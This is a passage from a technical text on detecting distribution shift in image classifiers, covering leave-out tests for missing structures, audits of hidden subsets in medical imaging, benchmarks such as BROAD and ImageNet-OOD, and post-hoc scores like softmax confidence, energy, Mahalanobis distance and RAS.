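An average can hide a single corruption like that one. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies 49 kinds of corruption to models that answer questions about images. It ranks the models by mCE but measures deployment risk by the worst drop in accuracy and the rate of severe failures. This seems right for anyone whose camera might produce the worst corruption every night.

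### Leaving a structure out of training

To test for missing structure, a team creates a gap on purpose. With dogs in raincoats as the example, the procedure is:

1. Find every image of a dog in a raincoat, including those in the validation set, and put a third of them aside for testing.
2. Train classifier A and fit its detector without any of the raincoat images.
3. Train classifier B and fit its detector with the other two thirds included, and remove the same number of ordinary dog images so that both training sets have the same size.
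4. Show both classifiers the raincoat images from step 1 and ordinary dog images that neither has seen.

This test can use classifier A alone, but adding B makes the result much easier to interpret. Suppose A's detector separates raincoat dogs from ordinary dogs with an AUROC of 0.80. If B's detector reaches 0.78, it flags raincoat dogs almost as readily even though B's training set contained them, so it is probably responding to something else, such as the dark backgrounds of rainy days. If B's detector reaches only 0.55, most of the effect comes from the gap in A's training data. Training each classifier several times will show how much of the difference is due to chance.

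The search in step 1 has to be thorough. If the training set has 300 raincoat images and the search finds 95% of them, 15 remain, so the structure is rare instead of absent. Pretraining causes a similar problem. A team that starts from a model trained on billions of web images can remove raincoats from its own data, but those web images almost certainly included raincoats. The test then measures the effect of leaving raincoats out of the team's own data, which is still useful if the deployed classifier starts from the same model.

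For a missing combination, the team removes only the images where the ingredients occur together. In the tank example, it would start with all four combinations and remove tanks on dark days, keeping tanks on bright days and forests on dark ones. For a missing class such as foxes, it removes the label as well and measures only whether classifier A's detector flags the foxes.

### Choosing what to leave out

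People who know where the system will be used can suggest good candidates. A dermatologist can list what appears on skin besides lesions, and a road engineer can list the signs that drivers rarely see. Records of past failures can provide others. Researchers have already removed ink marks and medical devices from training sets in this way. The list should include some structures that look much like the rest of the data and others that look very different. It should also mix structures that should change the label with ones that shouldn't.

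The result applies only to the structures on the list, however long it is. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) chose 64 unfamiliar classes for a test set in *In or Out?*, and they explain that the choice couldn't be random because there is no way to sample from all the concepts that might occur in deployment. Structures such as raincoats and road signs can't be sampled at random either, so if a detector catches 18 of 20 removed structures, the team can't conclude that it will catch 90% of those that appear later.

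A team can only remove structures that it already has pictures of, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. Missing raincoats is a proven weakness, but a detector that catches them may still miss umbrellas.

### Auditing for subsets that nobody labelled

Some candidates for the list are subtypes within the existing classes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied medical classifiers whose labels were coarser than the diseases. A "lung cancer" label, for instance, covers several subtypes of tumour that look different and have different consequences for the patient. The researchers tried three ways of finding the subtypes on which a classifier does badly, and reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

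In schema completion, an expert lists the subsets in advance and labels the test images accordingly. One classifier found 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but a radiologist's more detailed labels showed that it found only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thighbone. This method can test only the subsets the expert thinks of, and new treatments or diseases can make any list out of date.

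Error auditing looks for patterns in a classifier's mistakes. A radiologist who reviewed the errors of a chest X-ray classifier noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, had no chest drain, which is the usual treatment. The classifier's overall AUROC was a respectable 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It therefore did worse on the untreated patients, who are in the most danger. However, an auditor needs to see enough errors to recognise a pattern, so this method can easily miss a subset of three images.

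Algorithmic measurement uses a program to look for the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the images of each class by their features and compared groups with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, a difference that would have helped an auditor find the problem. On a set of limb X-rays, the same method didn't separate the subsets that the experts had found. The method can only work if the classifier's features already distinguish the subsets.

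### Rare and absent structures

The subsets in these audits were present but uncommon or badly labelled. About a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had no drain, and the training set presumably had many such cases too. Degenerative joint disease, one of the weakest subsets in the limb X-rays, made up 43% of the abnormal cases. The problem was that only 60% of the degenerative joint disease cases had the label "abnormal".

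If a subset is rare, the team has some labelled examples, so it can measure the error rate, give the examples more weight in training or collect more of them. If a structure is absent, the team can do none of this until someone supplies the images. Error auditing and clustering, two of the three audits, can't discover an absent structure unless it appears in the test images. A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so it tends to lack the same structures. Schema completion, the third audit, can reveal an absent structure as an empty row in the expert's table, as long as the expert included that row.

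An empty row doesn't prove that the structure will never appear. If 10,000 randomly chosen images contain no example of it, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a system that classifies 10,000 images a day would receive about three examples a day.

The leave-out test can also measure how the classifier and detector behave when a kind of image is rare rather than absent. After testing with no raincoat images in the training set, the team puts back one, then ten, then a hundred, retraining each time, and plots accuracy and detector score against that number. If accuracy recovers with ten images, collecting ten more pictures of each suspected gap may take less work than improving the detector. The detector score should fall as accuracy recovers. If it falls earlier, the classifier will still get raincoats wrong at some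 image counts without the detector warning the operator.

### Five shifts and no consistent winner

With separate results for each kind, a team can check whether one detector is good at everything. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) did this on a larger scale in *Expecting The Unexpected*. Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet as the in-distribution set and has five types of shift:

- new classes;
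- adversarial noise;
- synthetic images from two image generators;
- corruptions, with four kinds from ImageNet-C at the highest severity;
- multiple labels, where one photograph shows large objects from two different ImageNet classes.

The table gives AUROC times 100 for four detectors on a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. "Softmax" uses the highest class probability. The two "distance" detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, one in the network's last layer and the other averaged over all layers. The ensemble learns which combinations of several detectors' scores are normal for ordinary images, and flags unusual combinations.

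| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Distance, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| Distance, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
| Ensemble | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

The distance over all layers was the best single detector for corruptions and the worst of these four for new classes. On images with two objects it scored 26, far below chance, so it usually rated them as more ordinary than the ordinary images. Yet its average was within a point of the softmax detector's. The ranking also depends on the classifier. The distance in the last layer had the best average of the single detectors on the transformer but the third-worst on a ResNet-50.

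The ensemble is more consistent, but the full version can take up to 14 times as much computation as the classifier itself. A faster version adds only 19–25% and averages 82.7 on the transformer, which makes it the more practical choice for a camera.

BROAD covers only part of what this kind of test needs. Its new classes count as missing structure, and its photographs with two objects are close to a missing combination, but it has no test for a new part or object inside a known class, so a detector could do well on all five types and still miss the raincoat. Because all its corruptions have the highest severity, it also can't be used to test whether a detector would flag the milder damage at which errors begin.

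Guille-Escuret and colleagues also found that detectors ranked similarly at finding shifted images and at finding errors. This seems to conflict with the results of Guérin and colleagues, whose rankings differed between the two tasks. The discrepancy may be partly because BROAD's error test compares misclassified shifted images with correctly classified ordinary ones. It leaves out errors on ordinary images and correct answers on shifted ones, the cases where a detector should give different answers for the two tasks.

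The reversals can be even larger on simple data. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on a small network for handwritten digits. The GradNorm detector was the best at finding Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it scored 0 on digits with inverted colours. *TASTE* (2026) still reports large differences between datasets, kinds of corruption and types of shift.

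A harder test combines both kinds of shift. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the detector has to accept unusual images of known classes, such as sketches, and flag images of new classes. Fourteen existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.69, and the paper's new method reached 0.80. Good results on each kind of shift separately therefore don't guarantee that a detector can distinguish between them.

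### Test sets that contain known classes

A test for new classes is unreliable if its images contain objects from the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the collections that researchers commonly use as OOD sets for ImageNet. Objects from ImageNet's own classes appeared in 59.5% of the sampled images from a set of places and 57.0% of those from a set of plant, animal and fungus species. Sometimes the labels overlapped, as with "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay". In other cases the label was new but the picture included a known object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

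This puts a ceiling on the score. Suppose 57% of the supposed OOD images are really known, and a perfect detector scores them just like ordinary images. It wins every comparison for the other 43% and half of the comparisons for the known ones, so its AUROC is

$$0.43 \times 1 + 0.57 \times 0.5 = 0.715.$$

A worse detector could outscore a better one by flagging known objects that it fails to recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a desert road with a pole beside it. A strong classifier recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and its confidence counted as a mistake. A weaker classifier scored better because it recognised nothing.

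BROAD's results for new classes also have this problem, to a smaller extent. They average over three collections in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 2.5%, 4.9% and 20.2% of the images showed known objects. Cleaner sets now include NINCO, 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues each checked by eye, and ImageNet-OOD, a hand-picked set of 31,807 images that *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses.

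But their definition of a clean image doesn't suit every test. One of their examples of contamination is a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. By their rule the image is in-distribution because oranges are an ImageNet class, even though flying foxes aren't. A team that wants to find unfamiliar objects in familiar scenes needs its detector to notice the bat. Such a team should label the objects in each image and decide which of them matter, instead of discarding every image that contains a known object.

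### Pooled results

A clean test can still mislead if the team combines the results for the two kinds of shift. Suppose a detector catches 95% of 900 corrupted images and 40% of 100 images with missing structure. It catches 855 plus 40, or 895 of the 1,000 images, so its combined detection rate is 89.5%. A second detector that catches 85% of each kind would look worse, even though it misses only 15 of the images with missing structure and the first misses 60. If the test had contained 100 corrupted images and 900 with missing structure, the first detector's combined rate would have been 45.5%, with no change to the detector itself.

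Azeem and colleagues therefore report each type of shift separately and call an average score opaque and possibly biased. Spratling (2023) argues for a single metric in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*. He objects that some common measures use a new threshold for each OOD dataset, although a deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs. These measures also don't account for whether the classifier correctly labels the images that the detector accepts, so a classifier that labelled them at random could still score highly.

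Both objections are right, but they don't require a single number. A team can set one threshold on ordinary images, keep it for every test, and report for each kind of shift how many images the detector flagged and how many of the remaining images the classifier got wrong. A combined figure makes sense only if the team knows how common each kind will be in deployment and how serious each error would be, which it rarely knows for missing structure.

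The team should also report how many different structures the test contained. If the detector catches 40 of 100 independent images, the detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. If all 100 images show dogs in raincoats, the team has tested only one structure, and the interval applies only to dogs in raincoats.

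## What scores taken from the classifier can detect

Once a team has a test for each kind of shift, it can compare detectors. Those that need the least extra computation reuse the logits or features that the classifier already computes. Researchers call such a detector post-hoc if it doesn't require retraining the classifier. Many newer methods build on one of three scores: the maximum softmax probability, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance.

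### Three scores and the questions they answer

Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be the logits for $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these. A high value suggests an ordinary image, so the detector score is 1 minus this probability:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k.$$

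This score answers the question "Does one class clearly beat the others?"

The energy score uses the logits directly:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

The logarithm on the right, called the log-sum-exp, is close to the largest logit when that logit is much larger than the rest. So the energy score instead indicates whether there is strong evidence for any class.

The two scores can disagree, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. Logits of (6, 1, 0) and (2, −3, −4) give identical probabilities, but their log-sum-exp values are 6.01 and 2.01. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits. The energy score relies on this level being higher for familiar images, which is often true but not guaranteed by the loss.

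The Mahalanobis distance uses the features $h$ instead of the logits. The team computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around these averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that variation:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c).$$

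Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class average is (0, 0). An image at (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1, while an image at (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16. Both are 2 units from the average, but training images are rarely that far from it along the second feature. A high score indicates that an image's features are far from those of every class in training.

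### An example with three classes

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize dogs, cats and horses, and is then given three photographs. The first shows an ordinary dog, the second shows a dog under heavy sensor noise, and the third shows a dog in a raincoat. The training set included similar dog faces but no raincoats. The logits below are invented.

| Image | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Top probability | Log-sum-exp |
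|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (6, 1, 0) | 0.991 | 6.01 |
| Noisy dog | (1.2, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.46 | 1.97 |
| Dog in a raincoat | (6, 0.5, 0) | 0.993 | 6.01 |

A detector that flags images with a top probability below 0.7, or a log-sum-exp below 4, flags the noisy image but not the raincoat image. Changing the threshold doesn't help. The raincoat image has a higher top probability than the ordinary dog image, so any top-probability threshold that flags the raincoat image also flags the ordinary one. The raincoat image's log-sum-exp is lower by only about 0.003, which is far too small a difference to use.

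In this case the classifier's answer is still correct. But a fox with a dog-like face could produce the same logits, and so the same reassuring scores, even though the answer would be wrong.

The example is plausible because the logits are weighted sums of the features, $z = Wh + b$. Noise can weaken the features that support each class, which lowers the evidence for all of them. A new object beside a clear face may not change those features. The result in the noisy row isn't guaranteed either, since confidence can stay high on corrupted images, as it did in the CIFAR-100 results described earlier.

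A raincoat might also change the features without changing the logits. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the features can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. MSP and energy depend only on the logits, so they cannot detect these changes. Mahalanobis distance can, provided the network has features that respond to the raincoat, but it is also affected by feature changes unrelated to whether an image is unusual.

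### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the problem lies in the training task, so a better scoring formula won't remove it. Training a network to tell trucks from cars never penalises it for confusing a dog with either, so the network need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If a dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence.

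The researchers tested this by training a ResNet-18, a small network, on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs and measured how well Mahalanobis distance separated them from the three known classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. A plot of the features showed that the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats, which explains the low AUROC. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks using features that cats and dogs share.

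This example is close to a worst case because it has only three very different classes. A network trained to separate many breeds of dog and cat is much more likely to learn the details that also distinguish a fox. But the example does show that a network can classify the known classes with high accuracy and still have almost no ability to detect a new one.

Logits failed in the same way. A smaller network trained only on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet did badly on a collection of textures, where its confidence on striped patterns was about as high as on ordinary test images.

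Scores based on uncertainty also make the opposite mistake, treating images from the training distribution as unusual. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give them. A logit score measures only this uncertainty about the label, which is different from uncertainty about where an image came from. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the hand-picked collection of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

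The MSP detector was tested on 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unfamiliar images. With each threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images, it missed an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

### How much information the features contain

A poor result could mean that the features lack the necessary information or that the score uses it poorly. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labelled ImageNet and OOD features and is then tested on new examples of each. A real detector can't be trained this way because the OOD images aren't available in advance. The oracle's error therefore estimates how much error would remain whatever score was used.

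They also tried to improve Mahalanobis distance. Using both kinds of images, they found the main directions in which the features vary and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the best AUROC. Suppose the AUROC is 0.72 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 0.85 for the version with selected directions and 0.92 for the oracle (invented figures). Of the total error of 0.28, 0.08 comes from features that don't distinguish the images, 0.13 from irrelevant directions that obscure the useful ones, and 0.07 from other causes.

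In the real experiment, with two ResNets and two vision transformers, selecting the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it closed almost the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. But the best directions depended on what the detector had to find. On one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding both textures and the plants and animals of another collection, iNaturalist.

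A team that knows which structures to expect could use this result to choose directions from examples of them, but it has no way to choose directions for structures that nobody has foreseen.

The paper overstates its result when it calls the oracle's error irreducible for any feature-based method, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the features of one layer. A curved boundary might separate more of the images. Earlier layers might also contain information that the last one discards, which would fit BROAD's finding that the distance over all layers was best for corruptions. The experiment still gives a good estimate of how well simple scores on the last layer can do.

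A more accurate description of the training features also does not make a better detector. Mahalanobis distance models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of features. When the researchers gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the model described ordinary images less accurately but detected ImageNet-OOD images better.

A one-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Suppose ordinary images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD images follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally unlikely for an ordinary image, so a perfect model of ordinary images gives them the same score. Yet an OOD image is about 7.4 times as likely as an ordinary one to have the value 2, and only about 1/400 as likely to have the value −2. Whether a value suggests an OOD image therefore depends on the OOD distribution, which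 the model of ordinary images doesn't include.

### Combined scores, ensembles and larger models

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests an obvious remedy, which is to add MSP and Mahalanobis distance after putting both on the same scale. The sum beat either score alone on textures for some models, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If the features of an unfamiliar image match those of a familiar one, both scores fail, so combining them doesn't help.

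Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. The idea is to flag images on which the members disagree. If $\Theta$ stands for the choice of network and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big] + I(Y; \Theta).$$

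The term $I(Y;\Theta)$ measures how much the networks disagree. If one network gives "dog" 99% and another gives it 1%, the average is 50% and its entropy is 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement.

The paper objects that this kind of disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. As more images from the training distribution are added, the plausible networks become more alike and their disagreement vanishes, even though unfamiliar images still exist. Because a score based on this disagreement gets worse with more training data, it can't be measuring whether an image is OOD.

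In the experiment behind this part, the researchers trained a single linear layer, rather than an ensemble, on fixed features from a ResNet-18 to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the range of linear layers that would fit the data. As they added training images, that range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a single model.

The argument is convincing for that layer, because enough data determine its weights. It is weaker for the gaps that matter most here. Even a million more photographs of dumbbells with arms attached would not show which of the two rules is right for a bare dumbbell, so a method that gave weight to both rules could keep producing conflicting predictions for it. However, the members of a real ensemble may well all learn the same rule, because they share the same data and usually the same design.

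Detection improves slowly with scale. Of the twelve models compared, the largest was a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. Even for that model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best available detector scored well below the oracle. With MSP and a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images, a ResNet-50 missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD images and the largest DINOv2 missed 56%.

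### What the detectors respond to

If the scores are poor at detecting new classes, something else must explain their good benchmark results. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) looked for that explanation by building a test with new classes but photographs that otherwise resemble ImageNet's. Their results predate current detectors, but the method remains useful.

Most collections of new classes come from other sources, with different cameras, subjects and selection rules. A detector could separate them from ImageNet by these differences alone. Yang and colleagues therefore took their images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 standard classes come, so that both sets had the same collection process. They then removed classes in several steps:

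1. They removed the 1,000 standard classes and every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream, a standard class.
2. They removed all living things, because the category tree treats them inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't listed as a broader category of cattle.
3. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as part of a known one. If the only classes were dogs and vehicles, a classifier might have learned "animal" instead of "dog", and a cat would then be an unusual member of a known class.
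4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart by eye from the standard ones, which excluded violas because they look like violins. Another six hours went on checking for mislabelled images.

This left 637 classes. The careful selection excluded living things, so the set can't test whether a detector flags a fox. It also contains only new classes, so it can't test how a detector handles raincoats or bare dumbbells.

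To compare the effects of appearance and class, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unfamiliar styles, such as paintings and cartoons. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, according to each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, as measured by an independent network. At the same distance, the energy score and two newer detectors, ViM and ReAct, were better at flagging familiar objects in a new style than new objects in a familiar one.

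A photograph of an ostrich illustrates the effect. The classifier recognised it with almost 100% confidence, and every detector the researchers tried rated it as more ordinary than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. When they zoomed in on the bird, the classifier was still right, with 98% confidence. Judged by confidence, the zoomed-in picture was more ordinary than 95.3% of the new-class images, but the figure fell to 83.7% for energy and to about 61% for ViM and ReAct.

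They also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a detector's AUROC should be 0.5. It was 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored blurred images as unusual and noisy images as more ordinary than clean ones. These scores therefore respond partly to simple image statistics unrelated to what the classifier has learned. It is harder to say how much of a trained detector's response comes from these statistics, because training changes the features.

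The table gives AUROC times 100, averaged over 13 networks. In every column, the detector has to rate images of new classes from ImageNet-OOD as more unusual than images of known classes.

| Score | Known classes in ordinary photographs | Known classes, corrupted | Known classes in sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 55.5 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 30.7 |

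Values below 50 are worse than chance. Mahalanobis distance gave a sketch of a known object a higher score than a photograph of a new one about 69% of the time. Lowering the threshold enough to catch most of the new classes would also flag most of the sketches.

Newer detectors had looked much better than MSP on OpenImage-O, an earlier collection from a different source. ASH-B, for example, scored 90.1 there, compared with 84.6 for MSP. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B scored 79.5 and MSP 79.8, and none of the nine detectors improved on MSP by more than one point. Much of the apparent progress on new classes had probably come from differences in the photographs.

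Yang and colleagues found another reason to distrust small gains. The max-logit score, which uses the largest raw logit, was slightly better than MSP at separating ImageNet-OOD from ordinary images. It ranked the new classes almost exactly as MSP did, and the gain came from giving more ordinary scores to misclassified images of known classes. That is an improvement for finding new classes, but it makes the classifier's errors harder to catch.

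### Whether newer methods change this

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) makes it possible to check whether these findings still hold. It proposes a method, RAS, that changes an image's features before the classifier computes its logits. RAS first sorts the features of each training image by size and averages the sorted lists, which gives a typical largest value, a typical second-largest value and so on. For a new image, it replaces the largest feature with the typical largest value, continues down the list, and then calculates the energy score.

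For example, if the typical values are (4, 2, 1) and an image has the features (5, 1, 3), the 5 becomes 4, the 3 becomes 2 and the 1 stays the same, giving (4, 1, 2). This keeps only the order of the features, so a corruption that halved every feature wouldn't change the RAS score, though it would probably change an ordinary energy score. Ignoring such changes helps a detector that should accept corrupted images, but not one that should request a new picture.

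In standard tests with ImageNet and a ResNet-50, RAS raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 84.0 to 86.6. Guglielmo and Masana also tested full-spectrum detection, a harder version in which the detector should accept images of known classes even under a covariate shift and flag only images of new classes. The table compares the two tests. The average covers five collections, of which SSB-Hard and NINCO have the classes closest to ImageNet's.

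| Score | SSB-Hard, standard / full | NINCO, standard / full | Average, standard / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1 / 56.7 | 80.0 / 64.9 | 81.6 / 67.7 |
| Energy | 72.1 / 52.9 | 79.7 / 60.3 | 84.0 / 66.7 |
| Energy with RAS | 71.0 / 51.5 | 82.5 / 63.2 | 86.6 / 70.3 |
| ASH-S | 74.6 / 54.7 | 84.4 / 66.4 | 89.7 / 76.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.5 / 39.2 | 62.4 / 52.8 | 66.7 / 58.6 |

Every score performs worse when unusual images of known classes count as ordinary. The energy score loses 17 points on average and RAS loses 16, so RAS hardly reduces the problem Yang and colleagues described. In the full-spectrum test, plain MSP beats RAS on SSB-Hard and NINCO, as it also did with a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. RAS gains most on more distant collections such as iNaturalist, where its full-spectrum AUROC is 82.7, compared with 74.0 for energy alone.

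ASH-S, which sets small features to zero and enlarges the rest, has the best average in the table. Its formula divides the sum of all features by the sum of the largest ones, and this ratio is guaranteed to be at least 1 only if no feature is negative. With features of 5, −2 and −2, the total is 1 and the ratio could be 1/5, so the method barely enlarges the features it is meant to strengthen. Many modern networks have negative features. On a vision transformer, the average AUROC of ASH-S in the standard test was 22.7, far below chance, while RAS reached 81.5. A team that picked its detector from a table for ResNet-50 and then changed its network could end up with one that tends to rank inputs in the wrong order.

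AdaSCALE, another recent method, makes a tiny change to the image and measures how much the features shift. In the standard test on ResNet-50, it averaged 91.6, ahead of every other method in the table, but Guglielmo and Masana give no full-spectrum result for it. Without a full-spectrum result, a high standard average is weak evidence that a detector responds more to new classes than to new photographs of known classes.

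They also measured whether changing the features makes the classifier less accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and found that on average RAS and similar methods left accuracy about the same. This is reassuring for a team that wants to install RAS, but it doesn't show whether the detector flags the images that the classifier gets wrong. The team still needs the severity test described earlier to find that out.

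### Training on outliers

All the methods so far take the classifier as it is. Outlier exposure changes the training instead, by adding a collection of unfamiliar images and teaching the classifier to be unsure about them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'), u).$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on labelled images. In the other term, $x'$ is an outlier, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. With three classes, an outlier adds a loss of 3.54 before weighting if the classifier gives the classes probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. If it gives them equal probabilities, the loss is 1.10, the lowest possible. Training therefore lowers the classifier's confidence on outliers and may also lower it on other unfamiliar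 images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, one with a set of outliers, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, and one without. The model trained with outliers was better at detecting most of the collections with new classes. It was no better at detecting handwritten digits, probably because they look nothing like the natural photographs in the outlier set. It was also less accurate than the other model on ordinary test images. On images with a covariate shift, including 15 kinds of corruption and photographs of the same classes from two other collections, its accuracy was more than 10% lower.

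A plausible reason is that it is hard to train a classifier to have low confidence on everything strange but high confidence on a blurred dog. To see whether the trade-off is worthwhile, suppose that 200 of 10,000 images show new classes and 1,000 others have a covariate shift. If outlier exposure raises the detection rate for new classes from 60% to 80%, the detector catches 40 more of them. If accuracy on the shifted images falls by 10 percentage points, the classifier makes 100 more errors. The detector may flag some of these errors because the classifier is also less confident, but it would have to flag more than 60 of them to reduce the total number of undetected errors. Each flag would still require a referral or a retake.

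The measured trade-off comes from one small network, one set of outliers and one value of $\alpha$, and other choices could make it milder. But a team that expects corrupted images much more often than new classes should measure accuracy on corrupted images before adopting outlier exposure, because a test of detection alone would show only the benefit.

A related approach gives the classifier an extra class for "anything else". The same researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network put bottles and cans into the extra class, since they resemble cups, but couldn't reliably do the same with hamsters and mice. The extra class covers whatever resembles its examples, so the team has to know roughly what other inputs to expect.

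Neither approach is suitable when the structure missing from the training data doesn't change the label. If a team has pictures of dogs in raincoats, it should label them "dog" and train on them as usual. Using them as outliers would train the classifier to have low confidence in a correct answer.

### The case for these detectors

Guglielmo and Masana make a practical argument for post-hoc detectors, which fit into existing systems without retraining and with little extra computation. RAS takes about 6% longer than the energy score alone, and it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet only from 76.2% to 76.0%. Outlier exposure is harder to add because it requires further training. On this argument, a post-hoc detector that catches some new classes is better than none, even if its score doesn't directly measure whether an image belongs to a new class.

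Another reply is that if the operator wants to stop errors, uncertainty about the label matters much more than the origin of the image. The results for MSP support this. Yang and colleagues tested how well the nine detectors found misclassified images, counting every image from a new class as an error, and MSP scored highest in every comparison. Its AUROC was 86.9 when ordinary photographs were mixed with new classes and 80.8 when the known images were corrupted. A team with no detector should therefore start with MSP. But label uncertainty can't reveal confident mistakes, such as the dog that the network takes for a truck, because it is low for those images.

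Detectors built on pretrained image-text models challenge the argument's assumption that the classifier has learned only to separate its own classes. CLIP, the best-known image-text model, learned from pictures and their captions and can measure how well an image matches any phrase. Telling dogs from foxes would have helped it match pictures to captions during training, even if the team's labels are only "cat" and "dog".

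As an invented example, suppose a photograph of a fox has similarities of 0.22 to "cat", 0.27 to "dog" and 0.31 to "fox", which the detector multiplies by 100 to get logits. If it compares only the team's two labels, "dog" gets a probability of 0.993 and MSP passes the image, just as it passed the raincoat. With "fox" added to the list, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.018 and the detector can flag the image. The pretrained features make this possible, but only if someone supplies the word "fox" or a list long enough to include it.

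*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepts that extensive pretraining usually improves detection, but reports that MSP on a large CLIP model still missed 69% of ImageNet-OOD images at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images, compared with 77% for a ResNet-50. This result counts against using ordinary logit scores on a pretrained model, but it doesn't test the stronger version of the proposal, in which the detector also compares the image with words for unfamiliar things.

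As in the leave-out test, pretraining can make supposedly new images familiar. The researchers found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped suddenly among models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection the test images came from. This earlier exposure helps an operator if the objects that turn up in deployment are common on the web, as foxes and raincoats are. A clinic's own brand of surgical marker may not be, and a test with foxes wouldn't show how well the scores detect it.

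## Telling corruption from missing structure

As the cost example showed, two images can get the same detector score but need different responses. A single score could identify the kind of shift only if the two kinds produced scores in different ranges, such as 4 to 8 for noise and above 8 for new classes.

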